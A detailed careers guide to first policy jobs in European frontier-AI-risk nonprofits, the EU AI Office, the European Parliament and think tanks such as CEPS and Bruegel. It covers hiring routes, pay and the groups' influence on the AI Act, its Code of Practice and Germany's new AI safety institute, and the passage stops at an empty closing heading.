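# European frontier-AI-risk nonprofits as first employers for policy careers

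## The three kinds of employer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Seven European nonprofits work mainly on the severe risks of these models, such as that they could help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that humans could lose control of them. The seven are the Centre for Future Generations and its 2026 spin-out Arq, The Future Society, SaferAI, CeSIA, Pour Demain and the KIRA Center. All are small employers, and much of their policy work focuses on EU lawmaking in Brussels.

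Besides the nonprofits, someone who wants a first policy job in this field can look to EU institutions and general think tanks. Among the EU institutions, the main one is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that implements the EU's AI law and supervises the companies behind general-purpose models. General think tanks, such as CEPS and Bruegel, are research institutes that cover many policy fields.

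Besides a salary, a first job provides career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and visible work that a person takes to the next one. The three kinds of employer provide these in different proportions. An official may handle company files that outsiders never see but publish nothing, while an analyst at a nonprofit may publish a report under their own name within a year, based on public material.

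### The law behind the jobs

Most of this work depends on one statute, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The European Commission calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide in *AI Act*. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, which it sorts into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and allows "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts CVs or marks exams, only under certain conditions. A vacancy that mentions the AI Act may therefore have nothing to do with frontier AI.

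The part of the Act relevant here gives all providers of general-purpose models documentation duties. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Commission's list of such risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). Apart from the last two, these are roughly the risks the nonprofits work on. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets out how providers can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

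Recruits to the AI Office now join a working regulator. Until 2 August 2026, the Office could prepare and advise but not punish. It can now demand documents, run evaluations, request access to models and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover, as Stan explained in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

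### The Centre for Future Generations and Arq

Applicants who know this field from its 2025 publications will probably have the Centre for Future Generations on their list, and that entry most needs correcting. The Centre calls itself a "think-and-do tank" for emerging technologies. Its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) describes two legal bodies: a Dutch foundation, which holds the strategy and the money, and a Belgian nonprofit association in Brussels, which employs staff and dates from May 2023. When the board approved the plan in November 2025, Advanced AI came first among four programmes, ahead of biotech, climate interventions and neurotech. The AI programme's flagship proposal was a "CERN for AI", an international institute that would do potentially dangerous frontier research under democratic oversight, modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva.

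Within months, the board had moved the whole Advanced AI portfolio out of the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre explained in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that preparing for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) had gone from a niche to a mainstream concern in the EU institutions, and that such a fast-moving field warranted its own institution. That institution is Arq, a new foundation with its own finances and operations, led by Max Reddel, who had directed the programme at the Centre. The notice is undated, but Arq was advertising jobs with a deadline of 1 June 2026, so the split happened between the November plan and that spring.

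At least four of the eight people listed on the Centre for Future Generations' team page from before the split, *Advanced AI*, have also moved to Arq. Besides Reddel, they are Daan Juijn, who went from researcher to director of research; Alex Petropoulos, who went from analyst to chief of staff; and David Janků, lead author of a report on AI preparedness. Juijn and Petropoulos are named in Europe 2031's *About* (2026), and Janků's move appears in an event notice, the Brussels AGI Collective's *Future-Proofing Europe*. Small organisations that split can promote people quickly, though two cases are weak evidence for anyone planning on it.

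Arq describes itself as a Brussels think tank that prepares Europe for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of an industrial revolution. It is still hiring support staff. In May 2026 it advertised for an operations associate and an events associate on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a job site for people who choose careers by their expected social benefit. It presented the operations post as an early hire in a fast-growing organisation. The spin-out notice named no funders, so a candidate has reason to ask who they are.

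Arq is best known so far for its association with *Europe 2031*, an 18,000-word scenario published in June 2026 in which Europe responds too slowly to AI and loses the ability to decide its own future. Juijn and Petropoulos were among the authors, and Arq paid for the website and translation. The scenario deliberately deals almost entirely with European sovereignty, though its authors state separately that they see a serious chance of advanced AI going very badly, up to human extinction. Juijn told Science|Business (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*) that Europe should assume it has by default lost the race to build leading language models and should gain leverage elsewhere, in data centres and practical applications of AI. That is quite different from the CERN for AI that the same team was promoting a year earlier, although Juijn still supports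 some ambitious research bets. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the scenario may be a poor guide to Arq's agenda, but a candidate interested narrowly in the safety of models should still ask how much of the job would involve it.

The Centre still covers AI as one of several technologies, alongside neurotech, biotech and climate interventions. In 2025 it also launched an Enforcement Initiative, which examines how the EU's digital and data laws work in practice. The initiative presumably stays at the Centre, because the spin-out notice covers only the Advanced AI portfolio. But the Centre no longer has a team devoted to frontier AI, so the label "frontier-risk nonprofit" now fits Arq much better. The Centre's jobs page showed no vacancies in mid-2026.

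### The other nonprofits

The Future Society is an American organisation with a European programme. It began at Harvard in 2014 and is a US charity with 501(c)(3) tax status and a head office in Boston, according to the vacancy site EU Bubble Jobs' listing *AI Governance Roles, European Team* (2026). Its European staff work from Brussels or remotely within the EU on advice and advocacy, international coordination and policy research. In August 2026 it was recruiting at three levels, from analyst to senior associate, according to The Future Society's *AI Governance Roles, European Team (Analyst / Associate / Senior Associate)* (2026). These levels are informative for a beginner because few organisations of this size have a defined entry level.

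Two of the nonprofits are French, both based in Paris. SaferAI specialises in risk management, meaning how developers should identify, measure and limit a model's dangers before and after release. It rates companies on how well they do this and helps write technical standards. The work suits people who like methods and numbers. CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, was founded in 2024 and combines policy work with technical research, teaching and public outreach. Much of its audience is French, so speaking French matters more there than at an organisation that works only in Brussels.

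Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank with a Brussels arm, Pour Demain Europe, which had 5 staff in August 2026 and aimed to grow to 10 or more. Its recruitment notice describes two kinds of post. People on the policy track live in Brussels and deal directly with the EU institutions. Those on the research track work out the technical basis for the organisation's positions and travel to Brussels often. Research topics include standards, evaluation methods and "glass-box access", which means letting an outside evaluator look inside a model instead of only testing its answers. In a team of 5, one new hire changes the organisation, and a junior will do some of everything, whatever their job title.

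The KIRA Center in Berlin is smaller still, and its reputation rests on a few individuals. Philip Fox, who leads its European AI policy work, co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts. AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026) notes that Fox also co-wrote *Europe 2031* and a follow-up plan for the EU and its member states, the "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe" (September 2026). KIRA mainly offers the chance to work closely with one or two well-connected people, if it is hiring.

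These organisations cooperate more than they compete. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published a joint open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The three organisations asked for full enforcement of the rules on frontier AI, including fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what providers declare about their models, such as computing power and test results, and to back Canada's proposed international board for AI. Anyone who takes a job at one of the three will soon know people at the other two.

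### The EU institutions

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them. Frontier AI is only part of the Office's work. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units: one called AI Safety, one for regulation and compliance, and four that promote AI in some way, covering robotics, innovation policy, health and social purposes. A job at the Office can therefore mean either testing a model's ability to help hackers or helping hospitals adopt diagnostic software.

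Published staff numbers for the AI Office differ. The firmest come from a parliamentary reply that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave some time before August 2026. Pisonero Hernández reported the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*: more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission's web page gives "more than 125", probably an older count. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 in late July, and a few days later McNeil wrote that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 had been newcomers to the safety unit, it would have had nearly 80 people by the autumn, but New York Times reporters still counted about 40 at the end of September, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Either many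 of the 38 went elsewhere or had yet to arrive, or the 38 are the existing team. For estimating the odds of a post there, 40 is the best figure to use.

The European Parliament amends and adopts laws together with the Council, where national ministers sit. It has 720 elected members (MEPs) and offers several kinds of policy work. MEPs choose their own assistants, who draft amendments, prepare meetings and run much of the office. Each political group employs advisers who follow a subject for all the group's members. Permanent officials serve the committees or write briefings in the Parliament's research service, which published one on AI and crime in 2026.

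What an MEP's assistant works on depends on the MEP. An assistant to an MEP with no seat on the relevant committee will do little AI work. For an MEP who is active on AI, it can be most of the job. Examples include Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who criticised the Commission in autumn 2026 for weak enforcement of the AI Act, and Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, who joined the nonprofits' open letter in November. Applicants may want to look up what an MEP has worked on before applying.

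### The general think tanks

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) has been in Brussels since 1983. In its job advert *Events Assistant* (2025), CEPS describes itself as a think tank and forum for debate on EU affairs, with strong in-house research and a wide network of partner institutes. Most of its money comes from research grants and service contracts, so a junior researcher's subject depends partly on which bids succeed. Digital policy is one of its established fields, and covers AI regulation alongside data, platforms and telecoms.

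Bruegel, also in Brussels, is an economics think tank founded in 2005. It approaches AI through productivity, competition, labour markets and industrial policy. An economics graduate can do serious work on AI there without considering whether a model might help someone build a weapon. The main difference from the nonprofits is that neither institute centres on severe risks. As a result, the next employer can't tell from either institute's name which side of the AI debate a person is on.

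The table below puts the employers side by side. A dash marks a missing figure and says nothing about size.

| Employer | Base | Staff, with date | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arq | Brussels | At least 4 (2026) | Preparing Europe for transformative AI |
| Centre for Future Generations | Netherlands and Brussels | – | Emerging technologies, AI among them |
| The Future Society | Boston; European team in Brussels and remote | – | AI governance: advice, advocacy, research |
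| SaferAI | Paris | – | Risk management, company ratings, standards |
| CeSIA | Paris | – | AI safety policy, research, teaching |
| Pour Demain Europe | Brussels, with a Swiss parent | 5 (August 2026) | EU rules for frontier AI, evaluation methods |
| KIRA Center | Berlin | Micro-organisation (2026) | AI policy, contributions to expert reports |
| AI Office | Brussels | Over 140, of whom over 40 in AI safety (2026, before August) | Implementing the AI Act, supervising model providers, promoting AI |
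| European Parliament | Brussels and Strasbourg | 720 members, who hire their own assistants (2024–2029 term) | Amending and adopting EU law |
| CEPS | Brussels | – | Research and debate on EU affairs |
| Bruegel | Brussels | – | Economic policy research |

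## Getting hired, and what the job teaches

Most policy jobs that frontier-risk nonprofits advertised in 2026 were for people who had already done similar work. The clearest exception was the analyst grade at The Future Society, for people with up to two years of work experience and at most about one in AI governance. Analysts draft briefings, track new rules and help run events. The Future Society planned to choose them through a work test, three interviews and reference checks. On the application form, candidates had to assume that the field's final goal is an international agency that enforces safe AI development and prohibits unsafe training, and explain in 300 words how the EU could contribute. The job would probably not suit someone who disagrees with that goal.

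Pour Demain Europe's *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety* (2026) listed professional experience in AI safety or AI governance among its essential requirements. Applicants had to name their most relevant previous role and say which two organisations they would fund with $1 million, a question that is hard to answer well without knowing the field. But Pour Demain Europe encouraged people who met many but not all of the criteria to apply, so a relevant fellowship might have been enough.

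In May, CeSIA was hiring a head of policy analysis, someone to run communications, and an operations and executive associate (CeSIA, 2026). The head of policy analysis would manage a small team of analysts and fellows, so CeSIA has junior policy staff, though it wasn't hiring any in this round. Only the communications and operations posts required French.

Operations work at CeSIA or Arq is another way in. Whether it leads to policy work depends on the employer, and a candidate can ask whether anyone has made that switch. Internships are rarer. The Centre for Future Generations (2025) advertised one in public affairs, but for its neurotechnology team. Neither The Future Society nor Pour Demain Europe could sponsor a visa, so applicants to either needed to already have the right to work.

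### The Talos Fellowship

The main organised route for beginners is the Talos Fellowship, which takes about 50 people a year. Fellows start with an eight-week online reading group, in which each writes a policy brief, and then spend a week in Brussels. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams describes workshops there on the EU policy cycle and pitching new policy, as well as talks by people from the AI Office. Many fellows go on to a paid placement of four to six months.

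Hosts of Talos Fellows' placements include The Future Society, SaferAI, Pour Demain, the Centre for Future Generations and CEPS. Talos funds the placements, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025). A small nonprofit can so try out a junior for half a year at little cost, which may be one reason it advertises so few junior posts.

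For the spring 2026 round, the Talos Network took applications until 25 October 2025, and placements began the following April. Applicants completed a written application, a 90-minute test with a short automated interview, and a live interview. Hosts could then interview candidates too. Fellows who found no host still received the training but got no placement. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because many of the most important jobs in the EU institutions are open only to them. The minimum qualification is an undergraduate degree, but many fellows have a master's or a doctorate.

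In a fundraising appeal, the Talos Network reported that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) had moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. Their employers included the European Commission, CEPS and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The number is encouraging, but Talos counted it itself and had no comparison group. People who get through several rounds of selection might have found such jobs anyway. Talos has since issued a *Request for proposals* for a consultant to help evaluate its impact, so better evidence may follow.

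### The AI Office's 2026 call

The AI Office mostly recruits outsiders as contract agents, meaning EU staff on fixed-term contracts. The EU sorts them into function groups (FG). FG IV covers policy, legal and technical advisers, and FG III covers more clerical and supporting work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 such posts over 2027, all for enforcing the AI Act. They depend on the EU's 2027 budget and on its long-term budget from 2028, and the Commission may postpone or cancel them. The process has five steps:

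1. The applicant registers in the CAST database, which belongs to EPSO, the EU's staff selection office. Registration is always open.
2. The applicant fills in a separate form for the AI Office and chooses one of four profiles. The deadline was 8 September 2026.
3. The Commission stores the forms and searches them whenever a post falls vacant.
4. It may invite the best matches to the CAST test, a multiple-choice exam on a computer, or to an interview. Nobody can start without passing CAST, and passing does not guarantee a job.
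5. The recruit gets a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total.

Only EU citizens can apply, and they need two official EU languages. A separate AI Office vacancy required C1 (roughly the level needed to work comfortably) in one and B2 (upper-intermediate) in the other (European Commission, 2026). English counts as one of the two, so a native speaker of another EU language who works in English already meets the language requirement. The same notice encouraged applicants from 14 countries with too few nationals on the Commission's staff, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, but reserved no posts for them.

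Two of the four profiles require a minimum amount of experience. Legal officers need experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law: two years if they have a master's degree in law, or three if they have a bachelor's. That experience must include some hands-on compliance work, such as audits or investigations. Paralegals, the only FG III profile, need a relevant diploma and two years' experience.

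Technology specialists and operations specialists face no fixed minimum. Despite its name, the technology specialist profile includes social scientists who study AI's effects on society, forecasters, and people who combine an understanding of AI with expertise in one risk, such as loss of control. A policy graduate with a year at a nonprofit could plausibly fit this profile, but would compete with engineers who have tested models professionally.

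Slow hiring has been the Office's best-known weakness as an employer. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, blamed low pay compared with AI companies, a process that took several months and pressure to balance nationalities. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Two senior posts, head of the AI Safety unit and lead scientific adviser, were empty. In June 2024 the Commission had expected to announce both that summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

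The European Commission has since filled both posts in its AI Office. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, became head of AI safety in December 2025. The lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

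Junior hiring seems to have moved more slowly. Transformer reported that the Office planned to grow to about 160 staff by the end of 2025, but in 2026 it still had about 140. Departures may explain part of the gap, since at least two people left in 2025 for the UK's AI Security Institute. Someone who applied in September 2026 may hear nothing until late 2027, so it makes sense to take another job in the meantime.

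### Other ways into the institutions

The Commission also hires contract agents for AI work outside the AI Office. One example is the European Commission's *Policy Officer in DG RTD* (2026), an FG IV post in the research department's unit for AI in science and critical technologies. Someone in such a post learns the same procedures, but the work has little to do with frontier risk.

The usual first step for a new graduate is the Commission's Blue Book traineeship, a five-month placement with intakes in March and October. Trainees get a monthly grant, well below a salary, and have no right to a job afterwards. They can name the departments they prefer but cannot count on being placed in the AI Office.

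MEPs' assistants don't have to pass an EU recruitment competition, and many are already known in the office when they get the job. This can be the quickest way into an institution, but also the most exposed to an election, because the contract ends at the latest with the MEP's mandate, in 2029 for the present Parliament.

Permanent officials enter through EPSO's open competitions. Graduates usually start at grade AD 5, the lowest for administrators. Candidates who pass go on a reserve list from which departments may recruit, so they can still wait a long time for an offer. General competitions at this grade don't run every year. A contract agent who wants to stay in the Commission beyond six years will normally have to pass a competition.

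### CEPS, Bruegel and their peers

CEPS offers a more conventional start. Its *Internship on AI policy* (2026) describes a full-time, six-month placement in Brussels, open to students and, under a Belgian training contract, to recent graduates. Interns have a mentor, do desk research on AI governance, competitiveness and technological sovereignty, organise events and help draft funding proposals. The requirements included knowledge of EU health policy, perhaps left over from another advert, since the same unit also covers health. This need not deter a good AI candidate.

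CEPS's *Researcher/Research Fellow in AI Ethics and Policy* described work on three projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, with interviews as one of the methods. There may be a step between intern and researcher. The European Policy Centre, another general think tank in Brussels, for example, gives junior policy analysts one-year contracts.

At Bruegel, junior researchers mainly handle data and literature for senior colleagues, and a master's in economics with strong statistics is the natural preparation. A political scientist or lawyer who wants to work on AI will usually fit better at CEPS.

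### Pay

The Future Society offered analysts €53,900 a year and does not negotiate individual salaries. Associates, with two to five years' experience, get €69,500. The AI Office's call gives no pay figure, but the Commission pays all FG IV contract agents on one scale. In June 2026 the Joint Research Centre's *Project Officer, Artificial Intelligence Applied to Operations Management and Horizontal Activities* (2026) put the basic salary at €4,449 to €6,445 a month. The starting grade depends on experience, so a beginner can expect the lower end, almost exactly the €4,492 a month that an analyst at The Future Society gets.

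The two salaries are unlikely to be equal after tax. EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and may receive allowances for living abroad or for a family. The Future Society did not say whether its figure is gross or net. If it is gross, as advertised salaries usually are, an analyst in Brussels would pay Belgian tax and social contributions on it, which are among the highest in Europe. The Commission job would then leave considerably more to live on.

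| Post | Pay per month | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Commission contract agent, FG IV | €4,449–6,445 | Basic salary before EU tax; allowances extra |
| The Future Society, analyst | €4,492 | One twelfth of €53,900; gross or net not stated |
| Talos junior placement | About €3,300 | Talos's budget of €20,000 for six months; the fellow's share may be lower |
| CEPS intern, recent graduate | €1,200 | Training allowance |
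| CEPS intern, student | Up to €850 | Repayment of housing and local transport costs |

CEPS also pays interns up to €500 towards moving costs. Even so, €1,200 a month is hard to live on in Brussels without savings or family help. Pour Demain Europe and SaferAI promised only "competitive" pay, and CeSIA gave no figure. Applicants can reasonably ask for a salary range before they spend days on work tests.

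### What each job teaches

Small nonprofits give staff responsibility early. Pour Demain Europe tells applicants that 90% of operational decisions stay with the person doing the work, and that advisers carry their projects from the first idea to political or technical delivery. Someone who spends a year on a topic such as how companies should report serious incidents can end up knowing more about it than most people in Brussels. That knowledge is valuable to other employers in the field and to the AI Office, but it is narrow, so a transport ministry will value it less.

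Contract agents at the AI Office learn how the institution reaches a decision, including who has to approve a letter to a company, what evidence a case needs and when the lawyers step in. Outsiders can read about these procedures but rarely see them in practice. Contract agents may join case teams that investigate possible infringements, or help to write guidelines. They also make valuable contacts, because former colleagues move to other departments over the years. But they have little finished work to show their next employer.

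CEPS promises its interns that they will gain experience with EU-funded projects and their many partners, and improve their writing and political analysis. These skills are useful in almost any policy job, and officials and companies in Brussels recognise the CEPS name whatever field they work in. After two years, a junior at CEPS will probably know less about frontier AI than someone at SaferAI, but will find it easier to move to another field.

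### Who checks a beginner's work

Early responsibility is good for junior staff only if someone experienced reads their drafts. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher awarding grants through the funding platform Manifund, raised this problem about SaferAI. Gleave thought the organisation had quickly earned a good reputation after starting in 2023, but that fast growth under an inexperienced leadership team would probably strain its capacity to manage people, especially while it worked on standards, company ratings and policy advice at once. According to the grant page, many of the staff were junior, including the executive director, and most of the experienced ones came from neighbouring fields such as aviation standards. Gleave still gave SaferAI most of a remaining budget of about $125,000, which suggests the weakness was manageable.

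SaferAI has since acted on it. SaferAI's *Chief Operating Officer* (2025) describes a manager who would run hiring and induction, organise feedback and review major publications before release. The minimum experience was only two years in strategic leadership or operations. In June 2026 SaferAI was seeking its first research programme manager, according to Opportunities for Youth's *SaferAI Research Program Manager Position 2026* (2026), a repost of the advert. About 40% of that job is looking after people through regular one-to-one meetings, career plans and a new feedback system for the whole organisation. The new manager would work with a chief operating officer, so SaferAI had presumably filled that post. A junior who joins now should be better supported than one who joined in 2024, although building a feedback system in 2026 implies the old arrangements were fairly improvised.

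Large institutions also have gaps. The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head for about a year and a half, and its first recruits had to set up much of the work themselves. Candidates at any of these employers can ask who would read their drafts and how much time that person has to do so.

### Moves between employers

Published careers show that people move between research, government and nonprofits. Jan Brauner, a researcher at Oxford and the think tank RAND, became the first member of the AI Office's safety unit. Friederike Grosse-Holz joined the Office from the UK's AI Security Institute and Simon Möller from Google, according to Transformer. The two people who left for the UK institute in 2025 went the other way. Abate was a professor before joining the Office. SaferAI's head of policy previously researched employment and social policy at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic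 organisation, according to the profile *Chloé Touzet*.

These cases show that the routes exist, but not how often people take them. None of the named people moved directly between one of the seven nonprofits and the AI Office, which is the step that matters most to a beginner hoping to use a nonprofit as a way into the Office. They were also well into their careers. The Talos alumni, some of whom now work at the Commission and at CEPS, are closer examples for juniors. Before accepting an offer, a candidate can look up where the organisation's last few junior staff went next and ask one or two of them how they got there.

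## How the work reaches decisions

The seven nonprofits can't pass laws or fine companies, so their staff have to persuade people who can. How they do this depends on how far a decision has got. Early on, they try to get a subject onto the agenda. Once someone is drafting a text, they suggest wording. Later, technical committees turn the law's general duties into detailed standards, and regulators decide which companies to pursue. The nonprofits claim successes at all of these stages, but often in annual reports and job adverts, where they have reason to present themselves well.

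### Agenda: a CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the think tank's January 2025 blueprint for a CERN for AI "helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda". The dates make this doubtful. On 18 July 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already promised a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN (UKRO, *Ursula von der Leyen Re-elected as European Commission President*, 2024). The Centre published its first report on the subject seven weeks later and presented it as advice on making that proposal work (Centre for Future Generations, 2024). Before von der Leyen's promise, the EU's chief scientific advisers had recommended an AI institute for science spread over several sites, and their chair welcomed the July plan as their own proposal "gaining traction", according to European Interest.

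The Centre could still have shaped what came next, and its blueprint is specific enough to compare with the result. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* called for €30–35 billion over three years and an institution with its own research teams to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. In November 2025 the Commission launched the pilot of RAISE, a "virtual institute" that helps scientists use AI in fields such as cancer treatment (European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025)). The pilot received €107 million, about a three-hundredth of what the Centre had requested, according to BayFOR's *EU launches pilot phase for “RAISE”* (2025). RAISE was still a pilot at the end of August 2026. EURAXESS, an EU website for researchers, called it a "CERN for AI" in *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025),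 but in substance it looks more like what the scientific advisers had proposed.

In its annual report, the Centre makes a smaller but more convincing claim that the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report referred to some of the Centre's thinking on how AI could affect jobs. Such a reference at least shows that someone at the Commission read the work.

After its 2024 report, the Centre's team talked to EU institutions, governments, companies and civil society groups, and sorted the open questions into seven groups, such as who would pay and who would be in charge. It then looked for answers in research on how scientific institutions work. Much of the work at this stage suits a junior, who can write up such conversations, compare existing institutes and organise workshops like the one the Centre held with the news site Euractiv that January.

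### Drafting: the Code of Practice

The AI Office appointed independent experts to write the Code of Practice, and more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties commented. KIRA's managing director, Daniel Privitera, was a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter. KIRA had previously lobbied for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models and to put duties on their providers, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), part of the German parliament's public record of lobbying. As vice-chair, Privitera helped to spell out those duties. No other case in this section gave a nonprofit's staff such direct influence over a text. But the AI Office chose him as an individual expert, so KIRA could not have passed the seat to a colleague.

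Pour Demain, CeSIA and The Future Society worked from outside, through written submissions. Pour Demain Europe claims to have shaped the Code's provisions on serious incidents, access for outside evaluators and enforcement. The final text does have detailed rules on the first two. For example, companies that sign must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. They must also give some independent evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, which allows more thorough testing than the public product does.

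The AI Act already required providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so the experts had to write something on the subject whatever Pour Demain sent them. A submission could change details such as the deadlines, but Pour Demain doesn't identify any sentence that changed, and other participants may well have asked for the same things. An applicant could ask at interview for an example of such a sentence, and for the drafts from before and after the submission.

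Drafts came out every few months, and participants had only weeks to respond. A junior employee would compare each draft with the previous one, note what was missing and propose replacement wording. Pour Demain also coordinated the positions of several AI safety groups, which means many calls and shared documents.

### Standards: how to manage risk

The AI Act requires companies to manage risks but leaves much of the method to technical standards. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards. National standards bodies nominate the committee's experts, then comment and vote on the drafts. If the Commission accepts the finished standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. This gives the committee, which few people outside the field have heard of, a good deal of power.

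SaferAI takes part in work on the European standard for AI risk management. Outsiders can't easily check its influence, because the committee's working papers are confidential and a published standard does not show who proposed what. The standard supports the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, not those on frontier models. SaferAI's work could matter more later, because providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice only until a European standard covers the same duties. People who already know the committee will be well placed to influence that standard when it is written.

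Junior staff can be useful in standards work if they enjoy precise language. They might check whether a draft uses "risk" in the same sense throughout, or prepare a table of comments with a proposed change for each. The work is slow, and they may leave the nonprofit before the standard is published.

### Enforcement: more staff for the AI Office

Once the rules exist, a nonprofit can press for a regulator that can enforce them. Pour Demain published a report on the AI Office's funding and staffing needs and organised a joint statement with signatories from civil society and industry. Pour Demain says this work contributed to a statement by the European Parliament and to the AI Office's call for about 40 posts.

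Pour Demain claims only to have "contributed", which may be true, but the Office had other reasons to hire. It had known since 2024 when its power to fine companies would start, and it had missed its 2025 staffing target, so some of the new posts may fill that gap. Journalists had also reported on the shortage. The claim would be much stronger if someone other than Pour Demain confirmed it, such as an official or an MEP who used the report in the budget negotiations.

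A staffing report is a good first project for a junior employee. It involves counting posts, comparing the Office with other regulators and learning how the EU budget works. The finished report is easy to show to another employer.

### The German AI security institute

KIRA's campaign for a German institute is easier to trace than the other cases because German law makes lobbyists publish what they ask for and whom they send it to. On 17 March 2025, three weeks after a federal election, KIRA sent a three-page paper to the Chancellery and three ministries. *Tagesspiegel Background*, a policy newsletter, published the text the same day.

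*Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025) proposed a scientific institute that would spot new AI trends early, advise the government on national security and research threats that AI makes possible, but would have no regulatory role. Fox and Leicht argued that Germany could not count on Britain or the United States to share their findings in time. They also argued that Germany could not leave the job to the AI Office, because it has no national security mandate and companies may be slow to confide in their regulator. They wanted the institute to be a company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, so that it could hire quickly and pay well.

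On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI safety institute, which opened in Berlin on 31 August. Two existing agencies form its core. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). The table compares KIRA's requests with the outcome so far.

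| | What KIRA asked for | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Research and advice, no regulation | The same |
| Subject | Only risks to national security | Security and safety of advanced models first; broader later, including AI's opportunities |
| BNetzA | Clear separation | One of the two founding agencies |
| Legal form | Federally owned company | Undecided |
| Pay | Exemption from the rule that ties salaries to federal pay | Open, along with the legal form |
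| Budget | About €60 million a year | No concrete long-term plan |

The government did what KIRA wanted on the institute's role but has so far done the opposite on BNetzA. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could cause practical problems. BNetzA helps enforce the AI Act in Germany and can ask the Commission to act against a model provider, so a company may hesitate to show the institute an unreleased model. *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) reports that on 27 October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or money. People hoping to start a career there therefore can't plan on it yet.

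Even where request and result match, KIRA may not be the cause. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten months before KIRA's paper, Germany had promised to support such institutes, and Pralle and colleagues describe the decision as carrying out that promise. Fox and Leicht themselves mentioned an open letter in which German scientists asked for an institute. In 2026, a public debate about cyberattacks using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, brought the issue wider attention in Germany (Wählisch, 2026, in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

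Industry associations were asking too. The AI association KI Bundesverband wrote to members of parliament and ministries on 7 May (Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026)). In June, Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) called for a federally owned company, an exemption from the pay rule and eventual access to classified information. KIRA's entry in the lobby register lists the same three requests. Bitkom may have taken them from KIRA, or both may have started from SPRIND and the British institute. But Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, while KIRA had the equivalent of 2.25 full-time staff working on lobbying in 2025, so a minister probably had more reason to listen to Bitkom.

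The government doesn't seem to have adopted anything yet that only KIRA asked for, so KIRA's influence is hard to isolate. If Germany does choose a federally owned company, KIRA will have to share the credit. But the Seoul promise alone produced no institute for two years, and when Mythos made the subject urgent, officials had a design on file that was more than a year old. KIRA plausibly had some influence, though only evidence from inside the ministries could show how much.

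At an organisation of KIRA's size, a junior might collect the British figures for a paper like this, help draft it and track who has received it. Experience in a parliamentary office helps. Leicht, for example, worked for a member of the Bundestag until 2022. Longer projects, such as the 31-page study on computing capacity that KIRA submitted to a government consultation in September 2025, leave more room for a junior to write a section alone.

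### Inside the AI Office

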